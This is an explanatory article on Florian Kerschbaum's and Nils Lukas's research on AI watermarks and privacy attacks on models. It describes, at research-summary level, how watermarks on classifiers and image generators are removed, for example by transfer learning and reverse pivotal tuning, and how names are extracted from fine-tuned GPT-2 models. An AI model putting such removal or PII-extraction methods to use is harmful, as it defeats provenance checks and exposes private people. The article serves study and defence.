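# Florian Kerschbaum's research on AI watermarks and privacy attacks on models

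## Kerschbaum's path from encrypted data to AI watermarks, and how a watermark is tested

Florian Kerschbaum is a professor of computer science at the University of Waterloo in Canada, where he works on data security and privacy. Part of his research is on AI watermarks. A watermark is a hidden signal that someone places in an AI model, or in the images and text a model produces, and can later detect with a secret key. It gives evidence of where the model or content came from. Kerschbaum studies whether a watermark survives an attacker who knows how the watermarking method works and wants to remove it. He, the doctoral student Nils Lukas and others have often tested this by building the attack themselves.

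### A message hidden in grammar

Kerschbaum worked on watermarks early in his career, as a master's student at Purdue University in Indiana. His own web page dates the degree to 2000, while the University of Waterloo's *Professor Florian Kerschbaum* gives 2001. In April 2001, *Natural Language Watermarking* (Atallah, Raskin and colleagues, 2001) presented a way to hide a message in ordinary English prose. Kerschbaum was the fifth of its seven authors. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) cites the paper among the early approaches to marking text.

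It is hard to hide a message in text because changing a word usually changes what the sentence means. In an image, a few pixels in a blue field can turn red and the viewer still sees blue. Purdue News' *Purdue team develops watermark to protect electronic documents* (2001) quotes both lead researchers on this difficulty. The team got around it by hiding the message in the grammar and leaving the words mostly unchanged.

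A follow-up paper without Kerschbaum, by Atallah, Raskin and colleagues (2002), in *Natural Language Watermarking and Tamperproofing*, reviews how the scheme works:

1. Software parses each sentence into a tree that represents its grammatical structure.
2. A calculation with the secret key turns each tree into a string of bits, which nobody without the key can work out.
3. These strings put the sentences in a secret order. The lowest-ranked sentences serve as markers, and the sentence after each marker carries one bit of the message.
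4. Where a carrier sentence already yields the right bit, the software leaves it alone. Otherwise it rewrites the grammar and recalculates until the bit comes out right.

In Purdue's example, "Ships in the vicinity may provide some additional assistance" becomes "Some additional assistance may be provided by the ships in the vicinity." The markers carry no bits because rewriting them would change their trees, and therefore their place in the secret order. The key's holder reads the message by repeating the first three steps on the marked text, without needing the original.

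The scheme needs a long text. With one marker for every carrier, it stores half a bit per sentence, so a 32-bit message takes up 64 sentences. The text should be much longer than that, because the watermark is safest when it depends on a small share of the sentences. Swapping synonyms doesn't damage the watermark, since the tree records how a sentence branches and can ignore the particular words. Changing sentences from active to passive can damage it, because that changes the tree, and an attacker can do it as easily as the software can. The 2002 paper moved the message into trees that represent meaning, which also raised the capacity to several bits per carrier sentence. Its evidence was thin, as the team had marked texts of 12 to 36 sentences and called the results very preliminary.

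In that work, Atallah and colleagues treated only the key as secret, an assumption that matters for everything Kerschbaum later did with watermarks. Their adversary knows the scheme and can paraphrase, translate, insert and move sentences, but doesn't know where the bits are.

### Searching data that stays encrypted

For the next fifteen years Kerschbaum worked mostly on a different subject, computing on data that stays encrypted. *Florian Kerschbaum*, a profile by the Canadian computer science association CS-Can/Info-Can, gives the example of a cloud database whose owner wants it encrypted but still wants to search it, join its tables and add up figures by group. He was a software architect at Arxan Technologies in San Francisco from 2002 to 2004 and a researcher at the software company SAP in Karlsruhe from 2005 to 2016. He received a doctorate from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology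 in 2010 and joined Waterloo in 2017.

Suppose a hospital keeps its patient records with a cloud company. Ordinary encryption hides the records from the company, but it also stops the company from searching them, so the hospital has to download everything to find the patients with diabetes. As a simple remedy, the hospital can use a secret key to turn each diagnosis into a fixed code and store the codes beside the encrypted records. To search, it computes the code for "diabetes" and sends only that. The company returns the records with a matching code, and the hospital decrypts them.

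The cloud company never sees the word, but it sees which records share a code and how many there are. If one diagnosis is far more common than the rest, the company can guess which code stands for it. A serious design therefore needs to specify what the company can observe and include a proof that it learns nothing more. Kerschbaum gave two keynotes in 2016 titled "On Leaking Encryption", and he describes the aim of his work as "(some) provable security guarantees". The word "some" is accurate because practical encrypted search usually reveals some information.

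In machine learning, Kerschbaum kept the same approach of stating what the attacker knows before asking what can be guaranteed. From 2019 to 2025 he held a research chair in data security that Canada's science funding council, NSERC, ran with the Royal Bank of Canada. The chair's public summary, NSERC's *Florian Kerschbaum*, starts from the observation that others can easily replicate a machine learning model. Its goals for watermarks are to investigate how robust the existing algorithms are and to develop better ones that withstand the attacks found.

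Kerschbaum also continued his earlier research. In 2024 he, Lukas and a larger Waterloo group published on private inference, which lets a user get a neural network's answer without revealing the input.

A cryptographer can often prove that breaking an encryption scheme would mean solving a mathematical problem that is widely believed to be hard. None of the image-generator watermarks that Lukas, Diaa and colleagues (2023) discuss in *Leveraging Optimization for Adaptive Attacks on Image Watermarks* had such a proof or a certificate of robustness. Their designers had tried a limited set of known attacks and reported that the watermark survived. That claim is only as strong as the attacks they tried, which is why so much of the Waterloo work consists of attacks.

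### Who wrote which papers

Lukas was Kerschbaum's doctoral student from 2019 to February 2024. Lukas's thesis, *Analyzing Threats of Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2024), draws on five papers, four of which Kerschbaum co-authored. Those four present a way to recognise copies of a model (2021), a survey of watermarks for image classifiers (2022), a watermark for image generators (2023) and the attacks on image watermarks just mentioned, which appeared at a conference in 2024.

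The fifth is a 2023 study of how language models leak personally identifiable information (PII), such as names, addresses or phone numbers. Kerschbaum is not an author. Lukas worked on privacy for language models as an intern at Microsoft Research in Cambridge in 2022, and both hosts of that internship are co-authors.

In August 2024 Lukas became an assistant professor at MBZUAI, a university for artificial intelligence in Abu Dhabi. Abdulrahman Diaa, Toluwani Aremu and Lukas wrote a 2025 paper on attacking text watermarks (Lukas, 2025). Kerschbaum is not a co-author, but Diaa is one of his doctoral students at Waterloo.

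### What a watermarking method consists of

Lukas and colleagues define a watermarking method for an image generator by three procedures.

**KeyGen** makes the watermarking key, written τ: the secret random information needed to detect a given watermark.

**Embed** takes the generator, the key and a message *m*, and returns a generator whose images all carry that message. It may change the model's parameters or add a step that watermarks each finished image.

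**Verify** takes an image, the key and the message *m*. It extracts a message *m′* from the image, compares it with *m*, and returns a p-value, the probability that an unmarked image would match at least this well by chance. If the p-value is below 0.01, the watermark counts as present.

The key and the message are separate secrets. The message is the content of the mark, and the key determines how to read it.

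A useful watermark has to be effective, meaning that marked images look good and pass verification. It also has to be robust, meaning that nobody can remove the mark without clearly damaging the image or model that carries it. Testing robustness therefore requires measuring both detection and quality. For example, painting an image black removes the watermark, but the attack fails because it also destroys the image.

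How to measure damage is partly a choice, and for text Wang and Shang count edits instead. They call a watermark robust if it survives any change that inserts, deletes or replaces no more than a fixed share of the words or word pieces. This definition is easier to reason about mathematically, but a thorough paraphrase can exceed any such limit and still read well, so a real attacker would accept it.

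Verification also depends on what the verifier can access. With white-box access, the verifier can read the model's parameters. With black-box access, the verifier can only send the model inputs and see its answers. With no-box access, the verifier has only a piece of content, such as an image on social media, without the prompt that produced it. Developers have mostly used white-box and black-box watermarks to show that a model is theirs. Detecting a misused image requires a no-box watermark because the verifier has only the image.

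### The attacker who knows the method

Lukas and colleagues imagine a user who wants a provider's high-quality images without the watermark. The user has black-box access to the provider's model, pays for each image, and cannot afford to train a large generator from scratch. The user also has white-box access to a surrogate model, which here means a weaker public model that stands in for the provider's. The surrogate has to be weaker because a user with an equally good unmarked model would have no reason to attack the watermark.

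Most earlier tests of robustness used general-purpose damage such as blurring, cropping, rotating or compressing the file. An adaptive attack is a more demanding test, because the attacker knows KeyGen, Embed and Verify, though not the provider's key or message. The Purdue text scheme assumes almost the same adversary. The attacker can run KeyGen to make their own key, use it to mark images from the surrogate model, and practise removing those marks until it works before attacking the provider's images. The provider sees no failed attempts, because none of the practice touches its systems.

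Lukas and colleagues accept that a provider who keeps its algorithm secret, as the image company Midjourney did, shuts out adaptive attackers for the time being. This secrecy offers no protection against anyone who learns the method, for instance from a leak or a former employee. They also concede that attacking a real product would take substantial engineering. A successful adaptive attack in a laboratory shows that the method's security depends on more than its key, and a designer who claims robustness has to account for that. It does not show that a particular commercial watermark is already failing.

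### When do matching bits count as a watermark?

Three of the image watermarks that Lukas and colleagues tested use messages of 32 bits, each a zero or a one. Verify extracts 32 bits from an image and counts how many match the provider's message. In an image with no watermark, each bit has an even chance of matching, so about 16 will match. Detecting a watermark therefore requires deciding how many matches are too many to attribute to chance.

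There are 2³² (4,294,967,296) possible 32-bit strings. Of these, 43,081,973 match the provider's message in at least 23 places, and 15,033,173 match in at least 24. Dividing each count by the total number of strings gives the p-value for that threshold.

| Bits that match, out of 32 | Chance of at least this many in an unmarked image |
|---|---|
| 16 | 57% |
| 20 | 10.8% |
| 23 | 1.003% |
| 24 | 0.35% |
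| 32 | about 1 in 4.3 billion |

A score of 23 narrowly misses the 1% threshold, so the provider needs 24. If a marked image starts with all 32 bits intact, an attacker therefore has to flip only nine of them to bring the score down to 23.

Flipping too many bits can reveal the watermark, because an image with all 32 bits wrong is as suspicious as one with all 32 right. In 2023, Zhengyuan Jiang and colleagues proposed a test that looks for either the message or its exact inverse. Allowing both doubles the chance of a false alarm at 24 matches, to 0.70%, which is still under the limit.

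A longer message can tolerate more wrong bits. Lukas and colleagues used 40 bits for another of the watermarks. At that length, 28 matches are enough, so the attacker has to flip 13 bits instead of nine.

The formula assumes that each bit decoded from an unmarked image is independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. A real decoder may produce some patterns more often than others, so the true rate of false alarms for a given message can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. To compare methods on equal terms, researchers report the detection rate at 1% false positives, which is the share of marked items that a test detects when it wrongly flags 1% of unmarked items. That false positive rate is high for use outside the laboratory, since a platform that checked a million unmarked images a day would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them as machine-made.

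## Marks that identify a model or its output, 2019–2023

Kerschbaum's group came to AI watermarks through the problem of stolen models. Suppose a company trains an image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into categories, and sells access to it. A customer can send it thousands of pictures, record the answers and train a second model to give the same answers. Papers on model theft call this copy a surrogate model. The owner can hardly prevent the copying, because the customer is only using a service they paid for until they train the second model, but the owner can try to prove it afterwards.

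A good copy of a model agrees with the original on most pictures, but so does a competitor's independently trained model, because both are usually right. To identify a copy, the owner therefore needs answers that an independent model would be very unlikely to give. Kerschbaum and Lukas worked on two ways to get them: fingerprints, which are sets of test inputs that reveal oddities the model already has, and watermarks, which the owner has to add.

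### Mistakes that only a copy repeats

An adversarial example is a picture altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it, for instance by labelling a cat as a truck. Researchers usually treat such pictures as a security problem, but Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum used them as evidence in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (2019), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2021.

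To identify copies of a model, its owner needs adversarial examples that lead the original and its copies to the same wrong answer but don't mislead independently trained models. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum call these examples conferrable. They can exist because a copy learns from the original's answers and picks up some of its errors, while an independent model learns from the true labels and makes different errors. Most adversarial examples are unsuitable. Some fool only the model they were made for, so they can't identify a copy, and others fool nearly every model trained for the same task, so they would wrongly implicate a competitor who copied nothing.

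To find conferrable examples, the owner trains some copies of its own model, and also some reference models that never see its answers. It then searches for alterations that mislead the copies and leave the reference models alone. Each candidate picture gets a score:

conferrability = (share of copies fooled) × (1 − share of reference models fooled)

A picture that fools 90% of copies and 20% of reference models scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while one that fools every model scores zero. To test a suspect model, the owner submits the chosen pictures and counts how often its wrong answers match the original model's. This takes only black-box access, and the original model keeps its full accuracy because it is not modified.

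The experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet32, a shrunken version of the much larger ImageNet collection. The team copied the original model by training it a little further (fine-tuning), deleting some of its connections (pruning), and training new networks on its answers, including some with a different design. They also tried three extraction attacks from earlier papers and two new attacks aimed at the fingerprint.

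The conferrable fingerprint had a ROC AUC of 1.0, compared with 0.63 for an earlier fingerprint called IPGuard. ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen copy matches more of the fingerprint's wrong answers than a randomly chosen independent model does, so 1.0 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

That gap exists partly because the methods were built for different purposes. *IPGuard* (2021) uses data points near the boundary where a classifier switches from one answer to another, and its stated aim is to recognise post-processed versions of the owner's classifier. A new network that a thief trains on that classifier's answers is not a post-processed version, and its boundaries may be in different places.

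Two kinds of copying defeated the conferrable fingerprint. One was adversarial training, in which the thief trains the copy on adversarial examples with their correct labels. This makes a model resist small malicious alterations in general, including those that make up the fingerprint. The other was transfer learning, which starts from a network already trained for another task and adapts it using the owner's answers. The fingerprint withstood this when the thief had no access to the owner's dataset, but failed when the thief could use CIFAR-10 pictures.

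### Eleven watermarks and 29 ways to remove them

The simplest watermark for a classifier is a set of secret pictures with wrong labels, called a trigger set. The owner might take abstract images, give each a random category such as "horse", and train the model until it has memorised them. An unmarked model is unlikely to give the same answers. The owner has planted a backdoor, a hidden response of the kind an attacker can plant by data poisoning.

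By 2021 there were many such schemes, but their designers had tested each one against only a few attacks. Kerschbaum had co-authored two papers in 2019 that attacked watermarks of this kind. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), on which he is the fourth author, then put eleven schemes through the same tests. The title stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in computer security. The study appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022.

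| Family | Where the mark is | Access the owner needs | Schemes tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model independent | Answers to secret pictures chosen without using the model | Black-box | 4 |
| Model dependent | Answers to secret pictures built from the trained model | Black-box | 3 |
| Parameter encoding | The model's parameters or internal activity | White-box | 3 |
| Active | A few false answers that the owner's server gives to customers | Black-box | 1 |

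Many of the original papers gave no method for deciding how much of a mark a suspect model must show. To set thresholds, Lukas and colleagues generated 100 keys for each scheme and checked them against unmarked models, 30 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet, to see how often a match arose by chance. They set each threshold so that about one unmarked model in twenty would exceed it, which is enough for comparing schemes but would be weak evidence for accusing a competitor of theft. The thresholds varied widely. For a scheme with random labels on secret pictures, a CIFAR-10 model counted as marked if it reproduced about 15% of the labels. For Frontier Stitching, the threshold was 53%, because its mark consists of correct answers on slightly altered pictures, and unmarked models get many of those right too.

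They then ran 29 removal attacks. Seven alter each picture before it enters the stolen model, for example by blurring or compressing it. Fifteen change the stolen model through fine-tuning, pruning and similar methods. The remaining seven are forms of model extraction, which trains a new model on the stolen model's outputs.

A removal counted as successful only if the mark fell below its threshold and the stolen model lost no more than five percentage points of accuracy. The team treated the choice of settings as a game in which the owner and the thief each picked their best option and neither could gain by switching, so that a scheme wouldn't fail merely because of poor settings.

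None of the eleven schemes was robust. On CIFAR-10, a thief could remove any of the marks while reducing the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. On ImageNet, the loss was at most two points for ten of the schemes and three points for the hardest to remove, which deliberately mixes the mark with the features the model uses for its ordinary task.

Altering the input images often weakened a mark but seldom removed it. Extraction worked best, and transfer learning was its most efficient form. The researchers suspect that transfer learning works because the new model keeps basic visual features from its earlier task, so it never picks up a mark that depends on the original model's basic features.

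One scheme writes its message into the average of a layer's filters, the small pattern detectors inside an image network. Of the attacks that modify a model, only one removed this mark on both datasets, and the team had designed it around that averaging step. A designer who tested only the general-purpose attacks from that group could have concluded in good faith that the scheme worked.

The attacks were cheap. Training an ImageNet classifier from scratch took about 100 hours on one rented graphics processor at $0.43 an hour, or $43, and transfer learning took 23 hours and cost about $10. Data was a bigger obstacle, since a successful attack on ImageNet needed at least 500,000 pictures. These could be unlabelled, because the stolen model supplies the labels, but they had to be the same kind the owner had used. With pictures from a different source, almost all the marks survived on CIFAR-10,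 and the attack on ImageNet produced no accurate copy. A thief can easily collect that many everyday photographs, but medical scans would be much harder to get.

No single attack removed every mark on both datasets, so a thief who didn't know the scheme might have chosen one that failed. But the team reports that combining transfer learning with label smoothing, which trains the model to be less certain of its answers, removed all eleven marks on both datasets.

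They write that transfer learning alone removed every mark on CIFAR-10, but their table of results lists the active scheme, DAWN, as surviving it. This conflict weakens the claim that one method works against every scheme. It doesn't change the verdict on DAWN, because a separate attack, which queries the model with several versions of each picture and averages the answers, removed DAWN's mark on both datasets.

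An independent study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), had reached a similar conclusion two months earlier. It also covered eleven schemes, though all of them used trigger sets, and tested them on 55 marked models. It identified the same two causes, incomplete testing and the neglect of adaptive attacks.

Its results depend heavily on the standard of proof. Even when an owner needed a suspect model to reproduce only 10% of the trigger labels, an adaptive form of model stealing defeated the marks in 18 of the 55 marked models. When the owner needed 80%, the attack defeated all eleven schemes. The 10% standard is very generous to the owner, since a model guessing at random among ten categories would reach it by chance.

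Marks written into a model's parameters can be vulnerable to shuffling. The order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so a thief can rearrange and reconnect them without changing the model's answers. A detector that looks for the message in fixed positions then finds nothing. This attack broke only one of the eleven schemes that Lukas and colleagues tested. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to White-Box Neural Network Watermarking Robustness*, none of three leading methods survived it, across four networks for image classification, segmentation and video coding. A countermeasure in the same paper made the marks robust again.

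Lukas and colleagues published their test software so that designers could try new watermarking schemes against the whole set of attacks. They did not conclude that watermarking a model is impossible.

### Tuning a finished generator to mark every picture

A classifier's owner wants to recognise a stolen model, whereas the provider of an image generator often worries that somebody will use the model to make a harmful fake and deny where it came from. The provider therefore needs a no-box watermark, which must be in every picture the generator makes. Earlier methods trained the generator from scratch with the mark built in, which could take more than a month on one graphics processor.

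Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *PTW*, showed how to add the mark to a finished generator. PTW stands for Pivotal Tuning Watermarking, and the paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference. The generators in the study are generative adversarial networks, which learn by trying to fool a second network that tells real pictures from fake ones. Such a generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a picture, and the same code always gives nearly the same picture. The method relies on this:

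1. The provider trains a decoder, a small network that reads a string of bits out of a picture. The decoder's parameters are the watermarking key.
2. The provider makes a copy of the generator and freezes the original, which becomes the "pivot".
3. Both generators receive the same random latent code and each produces a picture.
4. The provider adjusts the copy so that the decoder reads the right message from its picture, while the picture stays close to the pivot's.
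5. After many repetitions with new codes, the provider releases the copy.

The adjustment in step 4 minimises a sum of two terms:

loss = (visible difference between the two pictures) + λ × (error in the decoded message)

The number λ sets the weight of the message relative to the picture. The first term is LPIPS, a standard measure that compares pictures by features a neural network extracts, which matches human judgement better than comparing pixels. The procedure trains on pictures the generator makes, so it needs no others.

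When trained beforehand, the decoder learns where changes do the least visible harm. In generated human faces, the mark was mostly around the eyes, nose and mouth, wherever the face was in the frame, while in animal pictures it spread over the whole image.

The researchers estimate that training StyleGAN-XL, one of their larger generators, from scratch on 256-by-256-pixel images of faces takes 552 hours on a single graphics processor. Tuning took about half an hour, roughly 1,100 times faster. Including the two hours spent training the decoder reduces the speedup to about 220-fold, though a provider can reuse a decoder for similar generators.

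Lukas and Kerschbaum measured picture quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a large set of generated pictures with a set of real ones, and a lower score is better. Adding a 40-bit message raised the FID by about 0.3 on small face pictures, a barely noticeable change. Longer messages reduced quality more, and 100 bits on animal pictures raised the FID by more than four points and left faintly visible traces.

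PTW carried 100 bits with about the same quality loss as the better of two earlier methods had at 20 bits. The comparison has a weakness because the researchers couldn't get the original code for those methods to work. They wrote their own versions and adapted them to already trained generators, and they suspect that one of the two methods does better when the provider trains the generator from scratch.

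### What happens when the attacker holds the parameters

Lukas and Kerschbaum tested two attackers. The first has black-box access and can only alter finished pictures. Cropping, blurring, compression and added noise all failed to remove the mark without spoiling the picture, as did a new attack that shrinks the picture and uses another AI model to fill in the lost detail.

The second attacker has white-box access, so it can tune the generator as the provider did. One such attack writes a second watermark over the first. It removed the original mark but noticeably damaged the pictures. The other, Reverse Pivotal Tuning, adjusts the generator towards a small set of real, unmarked photographs until the decoder no longer finds the message. The table gives the FID after each attack. The three generators started from different levels of quality, so the scores are best compared within each column.

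| | StyleGAN2 | StyleGAN3 | StyleGAN-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked generator before any attack | 5.40 | 6.61 | 2.67 |
| Shrinking and refilling (mark survives) | 11.51 | 11.34 | 11.62 |
| Second watermark on top (mark removed) | 8.34 | 9.71 | 8.83 |
| Reverse Pivotal Tuning, 50 photographs (mark removed) | 8.07 | 14.47 | 15.32 |
| Reverse Pivotal Tuning, 200 photographs (mark removed) | 5.47 | 6.65 | 3.52 |

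With 200 photographs, the attacker removed the mark and kept almost all of the image quality. That is less than 0.3% of the 70,000 faces in the training collection, and 200 photographs of faces are easy to gather. With 50, the attacker still removed the mark, but the images were clearly worse.

This is a problem for marks in openly released models, whose parameters anyone can download. The provider can't see what happens to the model after release or take it back. One capable person can remove the mark and share the unmarked generator with people who have no technical skill. A mark found in a picture would still be good evidence of its origin, and people who use the released model unchanged will keep producing marked pictures, but an investigator could learn very little from a missing mark.

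Lukas and Kerschbaum had hoped that watermarks would let providers release their models. Companies such as OpenAI kept theirs behind an interface and monitored users' requests, which raised privacy concerns and shut out researchers. After these results, the two recommended a more modest arrangement, in which a third party trusted by both provider and users would run the generator without recording requests or tampering with the watermark. This would give users privacy but keep the model's parameters closed.

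They claimed that their attack removes "any watermark", which goes further than their experiments. They tested generators of faces and animals that had been watermarked by tuning, and left open whether a mark trained in from the start would hold better. They also left newer text-to-image models to later work, and the 2024 attacks on image watermarks dealt with those.

A provider who only wants to prove ownership of a model has more options after an open release. The conferrable fingerprint survived fine-tuning and pruning, the easiest changes to make to a downloaded model. However, the owner must be able to query the suspect model, so the fingerprint can't trace an individual picture on social media.

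### Owners who need more than one defence

A company with a model worth stealing usually has other risks to manage. It may want the model to resist adversarial examples, and it may need to protect the people whose data trained it. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan reviewed how such protections interact in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) and found that combining them often makes marks of ownership less effective.

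Adversarial training, which protects a model against malicious inputs, weakens backdoors, and many model watermarks are backdoors. The original finding on the conferrable fingerprint was that it fails whether the thief or the owner uses adversarial training, so an owner who protects a model this way would lose this means of proving theft. Watermarks can also conflict with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one training record can change what a model reveals. A watermark depends on the model memorising a few unusual examples, which differential privacy restricts.

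Some watermarks and fingerprints can be combined with adversarial training. A watermark made from adversarial examples can survive this training if its alterations are larger than the ones the training covers. Dataset inference, a type of fingerprint, remained effective on adversarially trained models with an acceptable loss of performance.

Duddu and colleagues turned such cases into a rule that predicts a conflict when a later defence blocks the weakness an earlier one relies on, or overwrites the earlier one's changes. On 30 previously untested combinations, the rule reached 86% balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to pairs that work and pairs that conflict. The older rule of thumb, which was to apply the defences at different stages of training and use, reached 36%. Their tests covered classifiers, so the results don't show whether the rule also holds for language models and image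 generators.

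## Attacks that work through training data, 2023

A trigger-set watermark works because a model can memorise a few unusual training examples. This ability is a privacy problem when the examples contain somebody's name, and a security problem when an attacker planted them. Lukas published a study of each problem in 2023, but Kerschbaum co-wrote only the one on planted examples.

### Three attackers who know different amounts

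In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) asked how much PII an outsider can recover from a language model that a company has fine-tuned on private text. Their attacker has a generous form of black-box access, in which the interface returns the probability of every possible next token (a word or part of one) for any prompt.

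The study separates three threats by what the attacker knows. In extraction, the attacker knows nothing about the training data, has the model produce a lot of text, and collects the names in it. This alone can be harmful. If the data are notes on cancer patients, for example, a leaked name reveals that the person had cancer. In reconstruction, the attacker holds a sentence from the training data with the name blanked out, such as "In May, ____ had chemotherapy", and tries to fill the gap. In inference, the attacker also has a list of candidates that includes the right name.

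For extraction, the team sent each model about 15,000 empty prompts and collected around four million tokens. Tagging software picked out the names, and the researchers checked which came from the training data. A famous person's name may come from the model's earlier training on public data, so they discarded every name that also appeared in 13 million tokens from the public version of the model.

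### Why the words after the gap help

The study used versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that predicts text from left to right. An existing reconstruction attack gave such a model the words before the gap and took its continuation as the missing text. This ignores everything after the gap, which is nearly the whole message when the missing text is the recipient's name at the start of an e-mail.

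Lukas and colleagues found a way to use the rest:

1. Fill any other gaps in the sentence with guesses from a public language model.
2. Give the target model the words before the gap, sample many continuations and collect 64 candidate names from them.
3. Put each candidate into the gap and compute the probability that the target model assigns to the complete sentence.
4. Choose the candidate with the best score.

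The probability of the complete sentence has three factors:

P(sentence) = P(words before) × P(name, given the words before) × P(words after, given everything before them)

The older attack uses only the middle factor. The last factor is informative because a model that has memorised the sentence will assign a high probability to its ending once the right name is in place. The score is perplexity, e raised to the power of minus the average log-probability per token. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

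The new attack raised the share of names recovered from GPT-2 Large on court cases from 5.8% to 18.3%, and from the medium-sized model on e-mails from 0.7% to 7.3%. Its weak point is step 2, gathering candidate names, because the right name often wasn't among them. When it was, the attack chose it about 70% of the time on e-mails. An attacker who already has a list of candidates can skip that step, which makes inference by far the strongest of the three attacks.

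### What leaked, and what the defences cost

The team fine-tuned GPT-2 on three collections: facts from cases at the European Court of Human Rights, e-mails from the energy company Enron that a US regulator had made public, and Yelp reviews of health facilities. They tested two defences, separately and together. Scrubbing uses tagging software to find personally identifiable information (PII) in the training text and replaces it with a blank. Differential privacy limits the influence of any single record during training.

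These are the results for GPT-2 Large on the court cases:

| | No defence | Differential privacy | Scrubbing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction: share of training names recovered (recall) | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Extraction: share of collected names that were in the data (precision) | 30% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Reconstruction: correct guesses | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Inference from 100 candidates: correct guesses | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
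| Perplexity on unseen text | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

Differential privacy helps against extraction in two ways. The model outputs fewer real names, and these are mixed with so many invented ones that an attacker can hardly tell which are real. Inference is harder to stop, since the attack's 8% success rate with differential privacy is still eight times the rate from random guessing. With 500 candidates, the attack succeeded 51% of the time without a defence and 3.7% with differential privacy, compared with 0.2% by chance.

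Both defences made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Some of that decline is hard to avoid, because the undefended model's perplexity also rises to 14 if its owner masks the names in its output.

Differential privacy was less effective on the health reviews, where it only halved extraction recall, from 13.6% to 6.5%. On the court cases, recall without a defence was 9% for the smallest model and 23% for GPT-2 Large, but with differential privacy it stayed near 3% at every model size tested.

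The number of times a name occurred in the training data strongly predicted leakage. The relationship was linear, so a name that occurred twice as often leaked about twice as often. Names that occurred only once sometimes leaked from undefended models, but the team never saw this with differential privacy.

### What differential privacy promises

Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for every set O of possible results,

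Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how far one record may shift the odds, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The number δ (delta) allows a small chance that this limit fails, which the study set to one divided by the number of training records. The training software limits how strongly each record can adjust the model at each step, then adds random noise.

Lukas and colleagues used ε = 8, which gives a weak guarantee. Because e⁸ is about 2,981, a result with a 1 in 10,000 chance without your record could have a chance of almost 30% with it. The low leakage in the table is an experimental finding about particular attacks, which revealed far less than the formula's limit. The setting was realistic, though, as Apple's QuickType keyboard used two releases a day at ε = 8.

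The guarantee also applies to single records, so it protects the person who contributed a record better than a person whom many records mention. Suppose a few colleagues write to each other about Jane Doe's cancer. Differential privacy makes it hard to show that any one of them wrote a particular e-mail. But even without that e-mail, the model can learn Jane's diagnosis from the others. For someone who appears in two records, the factor grows from e⁸ to e¹⁶, which is almost nine million. This matters for the court data, where each record is a single fact from a case and the same person can appear in several records. A company could protect all of a person's records as a group, but it often doesn't know which records belong together, and protecting large groups makes the model much less useful.

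### When the training records have something in common

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a record was in a model's training data. In the PII study, such an attack had a ROC AUC of 0.96 against the undefended court-case model. Scrubbing reduced this to 0.82, and differential privacy reduced it to 0.5, which is chance. Tests like this usually split one collection at random into records used for training (members) and records left out (non-members). In *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues, 2020), Kerschbaum and six Waterloo colleagues had studied what happens when the members resemble each other, for instance because they all come from one hospital.

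They measured an attack by its advantage, which is the share of members it identifies correctly minus the share of non-members it wrongly calls members. For random splits they proved a tighter limit than earlier work had:

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

With a negligible δ, this is 0.05 at ε = 0.1 and 0.46 at ε = 1. At ε = 8 it is 0.999, so it rules out almost nothing.

The proof requires the records to be independent. If they aren't, limiting the influence of one patient's record protects that patient less, because other patients' records carry some of the same information. In the extreme case, where all *n* training records are identical, the factor e^ε in the proof becomes e^(nε), which is useless for any realistic dataset.

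Humphries and colleagues then ran standard attacks that make no use of such dependencies. They trained models on heart patients from one of four hospitals and took the non-members from the other three. They did the same with two Portuguese schools, and with two datasets that different researchers had extracted from the US census. In each case, the attacks did better than when the team shuffled the sources together. Splitting by hospital region in Texas had a smaller effect. When the team sorted census records into two dissimilar clusters, the attacks' advantage came close to its maximum at ε = 1 and above.

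Such an attack may identify the hospital more than the patient, and differential privacy does not guarantee that what a whole group has in common stays hidden. According to the paper, the method isn't broken, but developers who choose a large ε because attacks fail in tests with random splits are relying on tests that can badly understate the risk.

### Scrubbing, measured with its own tagger

The zero-leakage results for scrubbing in the PII study are less reliable than they look, because the same tagging software scrubbed the training text and later looked for leaked names. If the software failed to recognise an unusual name, that name stayed in the training data. If the model then produced it, the software was likely to miss it again and not count the leak.

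Taggers often miss personally identifiable information (PII). Lukas and colleagues cite tests in which a tagger found 84–93% of PII after training on human-labelled examples, and 77% without them. They describe their leakage figures as a lower bound, and explain that the best human-labelled collection, 1,268 court cases, was too small for training with differential privacy. Their conclusion that scrubbing can't fully prevent leaks is reasonable, but it rests on these error rates rather than on any leak they measured from a scrubbed model.

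### Does the leakage persist in newer models?

In an early follow-up, *Does fine-tuning GPT-3 with the OpenAI API leak personally-identifiable information?*, Sun, Zemour and colleagues (2023) moved to a commercial service and fine-tuned GPT-3 on Enron e-mails. With 1,800 queries to a model trained to sort e-mails into folders, they recovered 256 items that they counted as PII. Only 51 were names of people, and many of the rest were organisations or numbers.

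In *DMRL*, Wang and Cheng (2025) repeated the extraction test on GPT-2 Large and the court cases and reached 27% recall, compared with 23% in the 2023 study. Their method uses reinforcement learning to fine-tune the language model, so an attacker has to do more than send queries.

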